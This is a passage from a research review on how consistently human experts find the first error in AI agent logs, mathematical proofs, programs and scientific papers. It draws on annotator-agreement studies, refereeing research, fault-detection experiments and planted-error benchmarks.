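Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that such disagreement is often legitimate. They had three experts mark every step that contributed to the failure in 289 runs, which used the same task collections and kinds of agent team as Who&When. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another might accept starting with code. The researchers deliberately gave the experts no guidance on such questions, which probably increased the disagreement.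 But the LongRCA annotators had detailed rules and still chose different steps in 60% of pairs.

### Does length itself lower agreement?

The best evidence that length reduces agreement on where a run goes wrong comes from two sets of runs that Qi and colleagues labelled. With annotators from the same pool following the same guidelines, agreement fell from 91.2% on runs averaging 29 steps to about 52% on runs averaging 120. However, the short runs were conversations about flights and shop orders, where many errors break a stated policy, while the long ones required annotators to understand unfamiliar code. Those differences could account for much of the fall.

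Agreement can be low even on short solutions. The six annotators in the physics pilot chose the same step 43.4% of the time on solutions of roughly ten steps, close to the 40.3% in LongRCA Bench. After correction for chance, agreement was probably slightly higher on LongRCA Bench's much longer agent logs.

AI systems do worse at finding the labelled step in longer logs, though not consistently. In Who&When, the accuracy of three methods fell to nearly zero on the longest runs. In LongRCA Bench, the best method found the labelled step in 34.8% of runs with up to 63 steps and 18.5% of those with 64 to 129, but 23.6% of those with more than 220. Zhang and colleagues warn that the kinds of task also change between these groups. These scores measure agreement between a model and a human label, so if human labels are less reliable on long runs, the scores will fall even if the models perform as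 well as they do on short ones.

There are still good reasons to expect length to matter. Qi and colleagues found more local errors in longer runs, which gives annotators more candidates to choose from. Annotators with a fixed amount of time will also skip more of a longer log.

A controlled comparison would vary the length of a run while keeping the failure the same. Researchers could take failed runs of about 150 steps and make a short version of each by removing searches, repeated checks and other activity unrelated to the failure, keeping the original boundaries of the remaining steps. They would randomly assign annotators to the full or short version, give both groups the same labeling rule and no suggested labels, and count every disagreement before discarding any runs. A third version, which keeps the harmless activity but removes the repaired errors, would help separate the effect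 of having more to read from the effect of having more candidate errors.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 50% to 40% at the usual significance level, a study would need about 390 pairs of annotators per version. Comparing two versions would therefore take about 1,560 readings, not many more than the 1,343 labels Zhang and colleagues collected in their main round.

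## How mathematicians judge and referee proofs

The annotators in the studies so far mostly worked from written rules, and many had a reference solution. Research mathematicians usually have neither when they judge a proof. In 2003 the education researchers Selden and Selden wrote of "remarkably uniform agreement" among mathematicians about whether a proof is valid. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, point out that Selden and Selden had not tested this claim by studying mathematicians. Several researchers have since tested it and found that mathematicians agree about some proofs but not others.

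### Eight mathematicians thinking aloud

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight mathematicians at a regional American university to judge arguments in number theory and say what they were thinking as they read. All eight did research and had refereed papers, but none specialized in number theory. Weber presented the first four arguments as students' attempts to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is too. Four harder arguments followed, which Weber asked the participants to treat as submissions to an expository journal. Three of these were valid, and Weber had written the other to contain a flaw.

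Six participants judged all four elementary arguments in less than ten minutes. The harder arguments took much longer, and when Weber stopped after 45 minutes, five participants had seen only two of them.

When a step lacked a stated reason, the mathematicians sometimes proved it rigorously and sometimes relied on an informal argument or a few examples. Suppose a solver writes, without explanation, that n² + n is always even. One reader might observe that it equals n(n + 1), and that one of two consecutive integers must be even. Another might try n = 1, 2 and 3, get 2, 6 and 12, and continue reading. Both accept a true step, but the second reader would also have accepted the false claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, which holds for every n from 0 to 39 but fails at 40.

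The eight participants all agreed on two of the four elementary arguments. One disagreed with the rest on a third argument, and two did on the fourth, so pairs of participants agreed 75% of the time on the third and 57% on the fourth. Averaged over all four arguments, pairs agreed 83% of the time on proofs that a first-year student could follow.

### Tracking readers' eyes

Inglis and Alcock gave the same four arguments and two others to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University, and recorded their eye movements. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three arguments that contained clear mistakes, while the students did not. The mathematicians disagreed widely about the other three, splitting six to six on one.

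Researchers who study how people read proofs don't fully agree on these arguments either. Selden and Selden found serious logical errors in three of their four arguments. Inglis and Alcock saw clear mistakes in only two of them and thought the validity of the other two was open to dispute, so they did not score anyone's answers as right or wrong.

Mathematicians and students each spent about six minutes in total looking at formulas, but this was 45% of the mathematicians' reading time and 55% of the students'. The mathematicians spent more time on the words, where an author usually explains how one line follows from another. They also moved their eyes back and forth between consecutive lines more often. Alcock (Oxford University Press, 2016) noted that they did this particularly when the author hadn't stated the reason for a step. They were presumably looking for the missing reason, but eye-tracking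 can't show whether they found it.

Several of Weber's participants had said that they first skim a whole proof to see its structure, but the eye movements did not support this. On average, half of the mathematicians' reading time had passed before they first looked at the last line. The proofs were short, so there may have been little structure to look for, but *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) also found no evidence of skimming when experts read whole research papers. *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found negligible differences between reading a proof to check it and reading it to understand it. Mathematicians' descriptions of how they read are therefore not entirely reliable, and such descriptions make up most of the evidence on refereeing.

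### A true result with a doubtful proof

The argument that divided the 12 mathematicians evenly concerned exponentials and logarithms. The following argument, which is similar but not necessarily identical, shows how experts can disagree about such a proof. The aim is to show that the integral of 1/t from 1 to x is ln x. For any power k other than −1,

∫₁ˣ tᵏ dt = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1) / (k + 1)

If we call the right-hand side y and write k + 1 as 1/n, rearranging gives x = (1 + y/n)ⁿ. As n grows, k approaches −1, and (1 + y/n)ⁿ approaches eʸ. So x = eʸ, and y = ln x.

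The conclusion is true, and an expert could justify every step. But the solver assumes without comment that the integral of tᵏ approaches the integral of 1/t, and treats y as fixed even though it changes with n. Many textbooks define ln x as the integral of 1/t, so a reader who learned that definition may wonder what the solver is taking for granted.

One participant in the eye-tracking study said "I bet it works", but couldn't tell which definitions the solver was using. Another stopped at the words "By the properties of e", saying that the proof was probably valid but had many assumptions "hidden under the hood". Although neither doubted that the argument could be made to work, they might well have named different lines if asked for the first error.

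Inglis and Alcock suggest two explanations for such disagreements. Some mathematicians may have noticed a problem that others missed, or they may all have seen the same things but applied different standards. If some missed the problem, pointing it out to them should bring the mathematicians into agreement.

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one purported proof in undergraduate calculus. The participants disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. The researchers then gave those who had accepted it a reason other mathematicians had offered for rejecting it, but most did not change their minds.

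This suggests that the disagreement was mainly about standards. It isn't conclusive, because people who have just given a verdict may be reluctant to withdraw it. But the difference between pure and applied mathematicians is easier to explain by standards than by carelessness, since there is no obvious reason for applied mathematicians to miss more.

The participants who rejected the proof were also more confident than those who accepted it. This makes sense because a reader who rejects a proof can point to a fault, while one who accepts it has only failed to find one. The greater confidence of those who rejected the proof doesn't show that they were right. On a proof like this, both groups may have understood the mathematics equally well.

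### Proofs that nearly everyone accepts

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2019) summarize the results in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?* Of the participants, 62% accepted a computer-assisted argument as a proof, and 39% accepted a purely visual one. More than 98% accepted each of two typical textbook proofs, and everyone rejected an argument that offered only empirical evidence.

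Two mathematicians picked at random from this group would agree 53% of the time on the computer-assisted argument, 52% on the visual one, and more than 96% on each of the other three. Their average agreement over all five arguments would be roughly 80%. It would have been close to 100% if Weber and Czocher had used only textbook proofs, so the overall rate depends as much on the choice of arguments as on the mathematicians.

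Weber and Czocher found that the participants regarded the two disputed arguments as unusual, knew that other mathematicians might judge them differently, and considered their own judgments dependent on context. Weber and Czocher conclude that there is a strong consensus about typical proofs that use standard methods.

The calculus results limit this conclusion somewhat. A proof can look conventional, with no pictures or computer calculations, and still divide mathematicians because its author has left out some of the reasons. The textbook proofs were prototypical examples, so they were probably written to leave few doubts of this kind. A new proof by a student, a colleague or an AI system may use the same standard methods but be less complete.

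### Truth, rigor and context

Separating disputes about truth from disputes about rigor makes these results easier to reconcile. Mathematicians seem to agree well on whether a step is false, at least for short proofs, since they reliably rejected the three arguments with clear mistakes. They often disagree about rigor, meaning how much of the reasoning an author must write down, even when nobody doubts the result.

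Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, showed how far opinions about rigor can differ. They gave 112 mathematicians, including 47 PhD students, a proof from a well-known book of elegant proofs. The theorem says that if a finite set of points in the plane doesn't lie on a single line, then some line passes through exactly two of them. From all the lines through two or more of the points, the proof's author chooses a line and a point not on it that are as close together as possible. If that line contained three of the points, another point and line would be even closer together, which is a contradiction. The author supports the claim about the closer pair with a diagram and does not derive it in words.

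The participants rated how accurately words such as "careful", "precise" and "rigorous" described this proof, and their ratings varied widely. Inglis and Aberdein sorted the participants into three groups, putting people with similar opinions together. One group of 51 rated the proof high on precision, while the other two, 61 people in total, rated it low. The researchers did not ask whether the proof was valid, so a low precision rating does not mean that a participant rejected the proof. However, a reader who finds a proof imprecise is presumably more likely to object to one of its steps.

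Mathematicians' judgments also depend on who they think wrote the proof. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies and colleagues (2021) interviewed nine mathematicians about six arguments, which they attributed either to undergraduates or to fellow mathematicians. The participants evaluated identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author. Weber also found that mathematicians check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. This can be reasonable, since a teacher may want evidence that a student knows why a step is true, while a referee can often assume that the author knows.

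Disputes about rigor make it especially hard to agree on the first error when missing reasons count as errors. Readers with high standards will stop at an earlier omission than other readers, even if they all agree about every mathematical fact in the proof.

The philosophical paper *Rigour and proof* tries to explain, among other things, why mathematicians are so good at resolving disputes about validity. In ordinary mathematical life, a person who objects to a step can ask the author to justify it, and the dispute usually ends when the author does so or fails. The participants in the calculus experiment were judging a fixed text and could not ask its author, which may explain why some kept their original verdict after hearing an objection.

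### What referees check

Journals typically send a mathematics paper to a single referee (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010, *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*), often with few instructions apart from a deadline. Because there is usually no second judgment to compare with the first, refereeing produces many expert opinions about where proofs go wrong but almost no data on whether experts agree.

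Mathematicians also disagree about what a referee should do. Some consider checking the proofs the main task, but others think correctness is the author's responsibility. Geist and colleagues surveyed 13 journal editors, only half of whom expected referees to check every detail of a proof. About half thought referees did this well. Geist and colleagues also quote a much more pessimistic opinion piece by the mathematician Nathanson, who wrote that many papers in refereed journals, and probably most, "are not refereed". According to Nathanson, someone reads the introduction, glances at the proofs and recommends publication if everything seems okay.

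The most detailed evidence is in Greiffenhagen's *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2024), which draws on 95 interviews, nearly all with journal editors, and more than 100 referee reports and other documents. Referees typically don't read a paper line by line. They often know which places are critical and check those in detail, along with anything that looks suspicious. The author's reputation also affects how closely they check, though a good record in one area doesn't necessarily earn trust in another. Andersen found a similar pattern in interviews with seven mathematicians, who compared a paper's results with what they already knew and examined the surprising ones most carefully.

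Targeted reading is a sensible use of limited time, because an expert often has a good idea of where a proof is likely to fail. But a referee who goes straight to the critical lemma on page 20 and finds it false can reject the paper without knowing whether that is its first error. The referee can also miss a mistake in a passage that looks routine.

Greiffenhagen found that referees rarely find plain mistakes. More often they reach a point where they can't follow the argument and suspect a gap. The author then tries to fill the gap and often succeeds, but sometimes ends up withdrawing the paper. Two referees spent a whole summer on Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and emailed him questions every day.

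When a referee reports that a step is unclear, the author's reply helps decide whether the step was an error. An annotator with a fixed AI solution usually has to decide alone. Two annotators who mark different steps as errors count as disagreeing, even though two referees could ask about those same steps and both be doing their jobs.

The editors Greiffenhagen interviewed mostly worked for highly ranked journals, and Geist and colleagues' respondents thought checking was better at such journals, so these descriptions may make refereeing in general look better than it is. Even so, the editors did not believe that peer review guarantees correctness, and one interviewee said it "adds a bit of certainty".

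### Gaps that mathematicians accept

Every published proof has gaps, because a proof with every detail would be too long to read. The philosopher Fallis, whose work Geist and colleagues discuss, distinguished two kinds. An enthymematic gap is a step the author checked but whose details were left out for brevity, and an untraversed gap is one the author never directly checked. Fallis argued that mathematicians sometimes accept even untraversed gaps.

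The reader of a published proof usually can't tell these apart, since the phrase "it is easy to see that" appears in both cases. To find out, a referee would have to reconstruct the missing argument or ask the author. Greiffenhagen quotes a joke by the mathematician Boas about how little a reader can learn from the word "obvious". If Bochner calls something obvious, the reader can work it out in half an hour, but if von Neumann does, a reader who is a genius can prove it in three months.

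Mathematicians also rely on published theorems whose proofs they haven't checked. Geist and colleagues cite Hales, who discusses a 1,728-page proof by Almgren that underlies other work on minimal surfaces. Hales thought he would be lucky to work through it in a year, and wondered whether the reputations of the author and editors were reason enough to cite it.

A mathematician may have good reason to trust such a proof because the author is careful, specialists have studied it and the result fits with others. These are also reasons to think a gap could be filled, but they are evidence about the result or the author more than about the particular step. An AI solution comes with much less of this background, so an annotator who is as tolerant as a referee usually is may accept steps that nobody has checked.

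### Kempe's proof of the four-color theorem

Greiffenhagen mentions one of the best-known flawed proofs to be published, Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colors are enough for any map if neighboring regions must differ in color. Percy Heawood found the flaw 11 years later.

Kempe started from the fact that every map has a region with at most five neighbors. He removed that region and supposed that the rest of the map was already colored. If the neighbors use only three colors, the fourth is free for the missing region. If they use all four, Kempe took a connected chain of, say, red and green regions and swapped the two colors throughout the chain. The coloring remains valid, and a swap in the right place can free a color.

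This works for a region with four neighbors. With five, one color may appear on two of the neighbors, and Kempe used two swaps to remove it from both. Each swap is valid alone, but the first can change the chain that the second depends on. Heawood drew a map on which making both swaps gives two neighboring regions the same color.

A reader who checked the swaps one at a time would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in combining them. Heawood showed this with a concrete example that was difficult enough to reveal the problem. Some of Weber's participants used the same kind of check.

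Kempe's theorem was nevertheless true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to check a large number of cases, and Heawood used Kempe's method to show that five colors always suffice. A mathematician in 1885 who judged the result by its plausibility would have correctly believed the theorem but also accepted a faulty proof. Knowing that the theorem was true would not have helped anyone find the faulty step.

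One case can't show how often errors survive, and reviewing has changed since 1879. But early in the twentieth century, Lecat could already list about 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians.

### Graders with a marking scheme

People who grade proofs usually get more guidance than referees do. A marking scheme settles some questions of rigor in advance, so we can probably learn more about oversight from the disagreements that remain.

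In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had a graduate and an undergraduate teaching assistant in a proof-based computer science course independently grade 30 students' answers to a five-part problem by choosing items from a rubric. The two assistants chose the same item for solution quality on 130 of the 150 graded parts (86.7%). Of the 20 disagreements, 17 were on two parts of the problem, where agreement was 73% and 70%.

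Mahinpei and colleagues found that graders often disagreed because one of them had missed an error. In the calculus experiment, by contrast, pointing out a problem seldom changed anyone's verdict. The rubric and the shared conventions of a course probably explain the difference. Graders who already know which omissions to allow have less to disagree about, but they can still overlook a mistake.

Errors that both assistants missed count as agreement, and the study has no independent record of the students' errors, so the number that both missed is unknown.

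In *GTBench*, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) had three experienced graders judge AI proofs for 11 graduate-level graph theory problems. Five models answered each problem twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once without. The graders had reference solutions and did not know which model had written each answer. They gave each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and then converted their own scores to "correct" or "incorrect".

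| Pair of graders | Kappa, no step-by-step instruction | Kappa, step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| First and third | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Second and third | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The large changes in kappa between the columns reflect differences on only a few proofs. The graders considered about a quarter of the answers correct. At that rate, a fall in kappa from 0.77 to 0.48 means the first two graders disagreed on about 11 of 55 proofs instead of about five. The average kappa of 0.68 in the first column corresponds to about 88% agreement, close to the figure for the teaching assistants.

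Nader and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different views about partial credit. Their procedure probably added to it, because each grader decided separately whether a half-correct proof should count as correct. Two graders could both give a proof 0.5 and then return opposite verdicts. The graders also had trouble finding the main argument in one model's long answers, which averaged about 4,000 words without the step-by-step instruction and 7,600 with it.

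*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) reports higher agreement between graders on ProofBench, a set of 435 AI-written proofs of competition problems. Five experts with a background in mathematical competitions graded the proofs from 0 to 7. For the 41% of proofs that more than one expert graded, the scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. If graders picked scores evenly at random, this would happen 34% of the time. Chance agreement was probably higher than that, because most of the proofs were poor, so low scores were common.

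The experts had a detailed marking scheme for each problem, which listed the steps that earn points and the faults that lose them. In the example Ma and colleagues print, a minor gap loses one point. An expert who deducted that point and one who overlooked the gap, or considered it acceptable, would differ by one point and count as agreeing. The 87.5% figure is therefore weak evidence that experts agree on small gaps, but it shows that they seldom differ greatly about how much of a proof is right.

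None of these graders had to name the first faulty step. Their grades, like those given to the research-level proofs in IMProofBench, show how well experts agree on the quality of an argument. Experts could agree less on where the first fault is, since two graders can deduct the same number of points for different reasons.

### Formalization as a check on referees

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms and rules. Formalizing a published proof means translating it into a form that such a program can check. This tests the referees' work in a way that another referee could not, because a referee may fill a gap out of familiarity with the subject or trust the author's reputation.

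In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced the computer-checked version in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

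Expert review doesn't catch every error, even in a very important proof. After mathematicians announced that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, they found a serious gap in the part on quasithin groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004. Such discoveries can't give us a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors referees caught before publication.

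The theorem is nevertheless correct. Greiffenhagen's interviewees would have expected this, as most of them accepted that mistakes are unavoidable but believed that the community would eventually find any in important papers. It also fits the way referees work. A mistake that leads to a false theorem is likely to attract attention because it clashes with other known results, but one in the proof of a true lemma may have no visible consequences. Expert review can therefore be quite reliable about conclusions but much less reliable about individual steps.

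The classification is unusual, though, because generations of specialists have depended on it and some have spent years revising its proof. A paper with few readers may contain a serious error that nobody has had reason to look for. Mathematicians also tend to formalize theorems they already believe, so the errors they find are more likely to be repairable.

Formalization does not automatically produce a list of the errors in the original text. Someone formalizing a lemma may prove it in a new way without noticing that the published proof was wrong, so the number of reported errors is a minimum. A step that a proof assistant does not verify may be false, or it may be true but lack a reason that any specialist could supply. Someone still has to compare the formal version with the published one and decide whether the author made a mistake or left out something that readers could reasonably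 be expected to know.

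## Experiments with known faults in code and scientific papers

When two graders both overlook an error in a proof, they count as agreeing, so their agreement rate doesn't reveal the mistake. Researchers can detect such mistakes by using material with known faults, either planted or real and already diagnosed, and counting how many each reader finds. Most of these experiments come from software engineering and medical publishing.

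### Reading programs and running them

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, tested three ways of finding faults in short programs. Their participants were 42 advanced students and 32 professionals from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation who developed ground software for satellites. Each professional used a different method on each of three programs, which had 28 known faults in total.

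As code readers, the participants could not run the program. They worked out what each small part did, combined these findings into a description of the whole, and compared that with the specification. As functional testers, they saw only the specification and chose inputs to cover each kind of case, including extreme values. As structural testers, they chose inputs that would execute every statement in the source code, then checked the outputs against the specification.

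On average, the professionals found about half of the faults in a program. The published differences between the methods imply rates of about 60% for code reading, 50% for functional testing and 39% for structural testing. A reader who finds a fault has also located it, whereas a tester who sees wrong output still has to search the source code for the cause.

Readers did not outperform testers in every group. Reading and functional testing were equally effective in one group of students, and no method stood out in the other. In a later experiment of the same kind, inexperienced programmers were most efficient when they used functional testing. No group came close to finding every fault, and the two groups of students found about 55% and 40%.

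The testers' inputs made about 68% of the faults visible in the program's output, but the testers noticed only about 70% of those.

The professionals believed they had found 75% of the faults. Code readers' estimates correlated most strongly with their actual results (0.79), while functional testers' estimates were unrelated to theirs. If annotators are similar, a project that rechecks only the labels its annotators feel unsure about will miss many mistakes they felt confident about.

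Experience made a modest difference. The eight most expert professionals, who averaged 15 years in the job, found 5.0 faults per program, while the 13 juniors, with about six years, found 3.9. The choice of program mattered more. The professionals found about 75% of the faults in a program for handling lists, 47% in one for formatting text and 28% in one for maintaining a database.

Code readers found faults of omission about as often as other faults (56% and 54%). They had a specification that listed what the program should do, so they could notice when something was missing. Omissions are harder for annotators of mathematical solutions, who usually have to work out for themselves which cases a proof should cover.

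Even in a short program, the location of a fault can depend on a convention. In the list program, the routine that creates an empty list sets the list's end position to 0, but four other routines treat a list with end position 1 as empty, so they mishandle any list with one item. Basili and Selby count four faults, one in each of these routines. A reader could instead blame the routine that creates the list. Changing its 0 to 1 would repair all four routines, but it would break the routine that adds an item at the end.

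### Estimating the faults that nobody found

If each reviewer independently had a 50% chance of finding each fault, two reviewers would find 75% of the faults between them and three would find 87.5%. In practice, the gain from an extra reviewer depends on how much the reviewers' findings overlap. A method called capture-recapture uses this overlap to estimate how many faults everyone missed.

Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see what share of a second catch is marked. In code review, the faults that one reviewer finds are the marked fish. Suppose reviewer A finds 12 faults, reviewer B finds 10, and six of these are the same. B found six of A's 12 faults, so B's detection rate appears to be about 50%. If B's 10 faults are half of the total, there are 20. In general, if the reviewers find a and b faults and have m in common, the estimated total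 is

N = ab / m

A and B found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so the estimate is that both missed four.

This works if the reviewers read independently and every fault is equally easy to find. The second condition almost never holds. Suppose two reviewers check a program with 10 easy faults, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 11 faults, and they have 8.3 in common. The formula gives 121 / 8.3, or about 14.6 faults in total. Together the reviewers found 13.7 different faults, so by this estimate they missed about one, when they actually missed more than 16.

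A large overlap can therefore mean that the reviewers found nearly everything, or only the same easy faults. High agreement between annotators is ambiguous in the same way. More elaborate versions of the method allow for differences in how hard faults are to find, but they need more reviewers and still can't count faults that almost nobody notices.

The opposite problem arises when reviewers look for different things. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists examined reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Two human reviewers of the same paper overlapped on only 3.4% of their points. If each made ten points and had 3.4% of them in common, the formula would estimate almost 300 possible points, but each paper is unlikely to have had that many faults. Reviewers choose which criticisms to make and often have different specialties, so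 a low overlap doesn't show that they missed most of the errors.

Capture-recapture also requires each reviewer to list every fault they can find, so researchers can't apply it to labels from annotators who stopped at the first error.

### Debugging with a failing test

A developer debugging a program knows that something is wrong and has to find out where. In *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (2017), Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues gave 12 people, 11 of them professional software engineers, 27 real bugs from the widely used programs find and grep. For each bug, the participants received a short report, the source code and a test that failed because of the bug. They listed the pieces of code needed to explain the cause, wrote a diagnosis and submitted a fix.

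For most of the bugs, more than 75% of participants named the same location. This is considerably higher than the agreement on first errors in physics solutions or agent logs, but the measure was more lenient because participants could list up to five regions of code, and a location counted if it appeared anywhere in a participant's list. If 75% of participants include a location, two of them picked at random will both include it only about 56% of the time. For a typical bug, between half and two thirds of participants named the second most common location.

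Participants agreed more on the explanation, and on average about 10 of the 12 gave essentially the same diagnosis. Those who gave a different one were less confident, which is more encouraging than the self-estimates of Basili and Selby's programmers.

One of the bugs shows why people can agree on an explanation without agreeing on a single location. The find program has an option to list files less than a given number of days old. To list files less than two days old, a user types "-2", but the program lists files exactly two days old. It calls a function that reads the minus sign and moves a pointer past it, then calls the same function again. By the second call, the pointer is at "2", so the function treats the number as a request for an exact match.

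The fault could be in the function, because it moves a pointer that other code still needs. It could also be in the code that makes the first call without saving the pointer's position, or the code that makes the second call without restoring it. The participants fixed the bug correctly in several ways, such as restoring the pointer after the first call or giving the function a copy. For 18 of the 27 bugs, at least one correct fix differed in concept from the original developer's. A benchmark that counted only the lines the original developer changed would mark some correct answers as wrong.

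The participants were less good at repairing the bugs than at explaining them. Of 290 fixes, 282 (97%) passed the test that had previously failed, but the researchers reviewed the code and found only 182 (63%) correct. About 35% of the passing fixes were therefore wrong. Of the 108 incorrect fixes, 60 broke something that had worked before, 22 solved only part of the problem, and 19 treated a symptom. For example, a participant could stop a check from failing by deleting it.

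A passing test is like a correct final answer. The participants could confirm that the program now gave the right result in one case, but many had reached that result with a faulty fix. They knew about the test and had to pass it, so the 97% figure is weak evidence of their skill.

The researchers invited 89 people, and these results come from the 12 who finished. The work took two or three days and involved two unfamiliar programs totaling 36,000 lines of code, so those who stayed were probably more capable or persistent than average. The researchers also treat the participants' shared diagnoses as ground truth, so this is partly another study of agreement. However, the failing tests and the original developers' fixes are evidence that doesn't depend on the participants' opinions.

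### Why running the code helps

A failing test shows that there is a fault and gives the developer a symptom to trace backward from. The developer can also pause the program at any line, compare its values with the expected ones, and test a theory by changing the code and running it again. Some participants in Böhme and colleagues' study altered the failing input until the program worked, then compared the two runs to find where they diverged.

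Readers of prose can rarely do anything similar. In the coat problem, a reader can check step 3 by multiplying 140 by 0.8. But a reader who suspects that a lemma fails in some unusual case has to construct that case, and another reader may dispute whether it satisfies the lemma's conditions. A sentence in a proof may also have more than one reasonable interpretation, whereas a program behaves only one way on a given input in a fixed environment.

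Locating a fault in code can still be hard. Hirsch and Hofer (2021) surveyed 102 programmers about bugs they had recently fixed, and found that locating a bug was harder than reproducing or fixing it. Böhme and colleagues' participants spent an average of 32 minutes on diagnosis and 16 on the fix. In one case, the program corrupted its memory in one place and crashed far away from it. Three of the four bugs that participants rated very difficult to diagnose needed only a one-line fix.

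Running the code shows what happened, but not which of several cooperating parts should have behaved differently. In the example from `find`, a debugger would show everyone the same pointer moving at the same moment. Which function was responsible for preserving the pointer's position depends on the program's design.

### Why reverts don't measure missed faults

Companies don't have a list of the faults in their own code, so they watch indirect signs, such as how often developers revert (undo) a change. He, Agarwal and colleagues (*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Yet the share of changes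 that were reverts declined slightly.

The missing reviews might still have caught faults. Developers revert a change only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo it rather than repair it later. Suppose developers introduce 40 faults in every thousand changes and notice and revert a quarter of them, which makes ten reverts. If the number of faults doubles to 80 but developers revert only an eighth of them, there are still ten reverts, but the number of faults left in the code rises from 30 to 70.

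He and colleagues acknowledge that not all defects lead to reverts, and conclude only that they saw no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, but the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones. To measure how many faults reviewers missed, the company would have needed to know about some of the faults in advance.

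### Medical papers with planted errors

In a trial published in 1998, researchers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, took a paper that the journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on an average of two of the weaknesses.

The researchers hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports. Neither change affected how many weaknesses the reviewers found, but reviewers who didn't know who had written the paper were less likely to recommend rejection. Their odds of doing so were about half those of the other reviewers, although the estimate was imprecise.

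*What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported on a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. The results appear in *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about peer review and predatory publishers. Three papers each contained nine major and five minor planted errors, and between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 to about 3 major errors per paper, or roughly 30% of the nine.

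The reviewers also differed a good deal in how many errors they found. If they had all been equally likely to spot any given error, the standard deviation for the paper with the lowest average would have been at most about 1.4 errors, but it was 1.9. Some reviewers evidently read more thoroughly than others, or knew how to recognize more kinds of error.

Schroter and colleagues also tested whether training helps reviewers detect errors. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, later combined the available studies and concluded that training may help slightly.

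The reviewers may have been able to find more errors than these low detection rates suggest. A reviewer normally advises an editor and doesn't need to list every fault, so someone who has found two fatal problems can recommend rejection and stop reading carefully. Annotators who have to check every step would probably do better.

The results nevertheless suggest that missed errors could make first-error labels very unreliable when a text contains several errors, as in the earlier example of a trace with three errors. If each reviewer independently had a one in three chance of noticing each of nine errors in a paper, 97% of reviewers would correctly call it flawed, but two reviewers who each found at least one error would agree on which came first only about 21% of the time.

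### Errors planted by AI models

Planting errors by hand is slow, so *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to plant them in papers from ICML 2025, a major machine-learning conference. A model listed a paper's main claims, then rewrote one or more passages to introduce a conceptual error that undermined one of them. The text had to stay coherent, and the error had to be detectable from the paper alone. A fresh copy of the same model then searched for the error, and the researchers discarded any error it found. This left 713 modified papers, each with one planted error.

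The researchers tested AI models, not people, on these papers. GPT 5, the best of the five models, located the planted error in 39.1% of the papers when it could name up to ten passages, and in 9.0% when only its top choice counted. Newer models would probably do better.

Xi and colleagues also had three graduate-level machine-learning researchers check the scoring, with two of them judging each model's answer on a sample of papers. Although the annotators only had to decide whether the model had found the planted error, not find it themselves, they disagreed on 32 of 285 answers (11%), with an alpha of 0.73.

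The 11% disagreement rate makes the task look easier than it was, because most answers were clear failures. The two annotators agreed that the model had missed the error in 190 cases and found it in 63. They disagreed in the other 32, about a third of the 95 cases in which at least one of them gave the model credit.

One likely reason is that a planted error can affect more than one passage. If a model changes the description of what an algorithm does, a statement elsewhere about the algorithm's speed may also become false. Xi and colleagues had a model collect all the passages that an error affected, and they accepted an answer that pointed to any of them. An annotator could reasonably hesitate over an answer that quotes an affected passage but explains the problem vaguely or incorrectly.

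The automatic scoring matched the annotators' judgment in 246 of the 253 cases where the annotators agreed with each other. The researchers left out the 32 disputed answers, so the comparison doesn't show how the scoring handles difficult cases.

Annotators checked 118 of the planted errors and judged 110 to be valid. The other eight mostly restated an assumption or pointed out a limitation that the paper already had. If about 7% of the benchmark is like this, even a perfect reader would lose some marks.

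### How planted faults differ from natural ones

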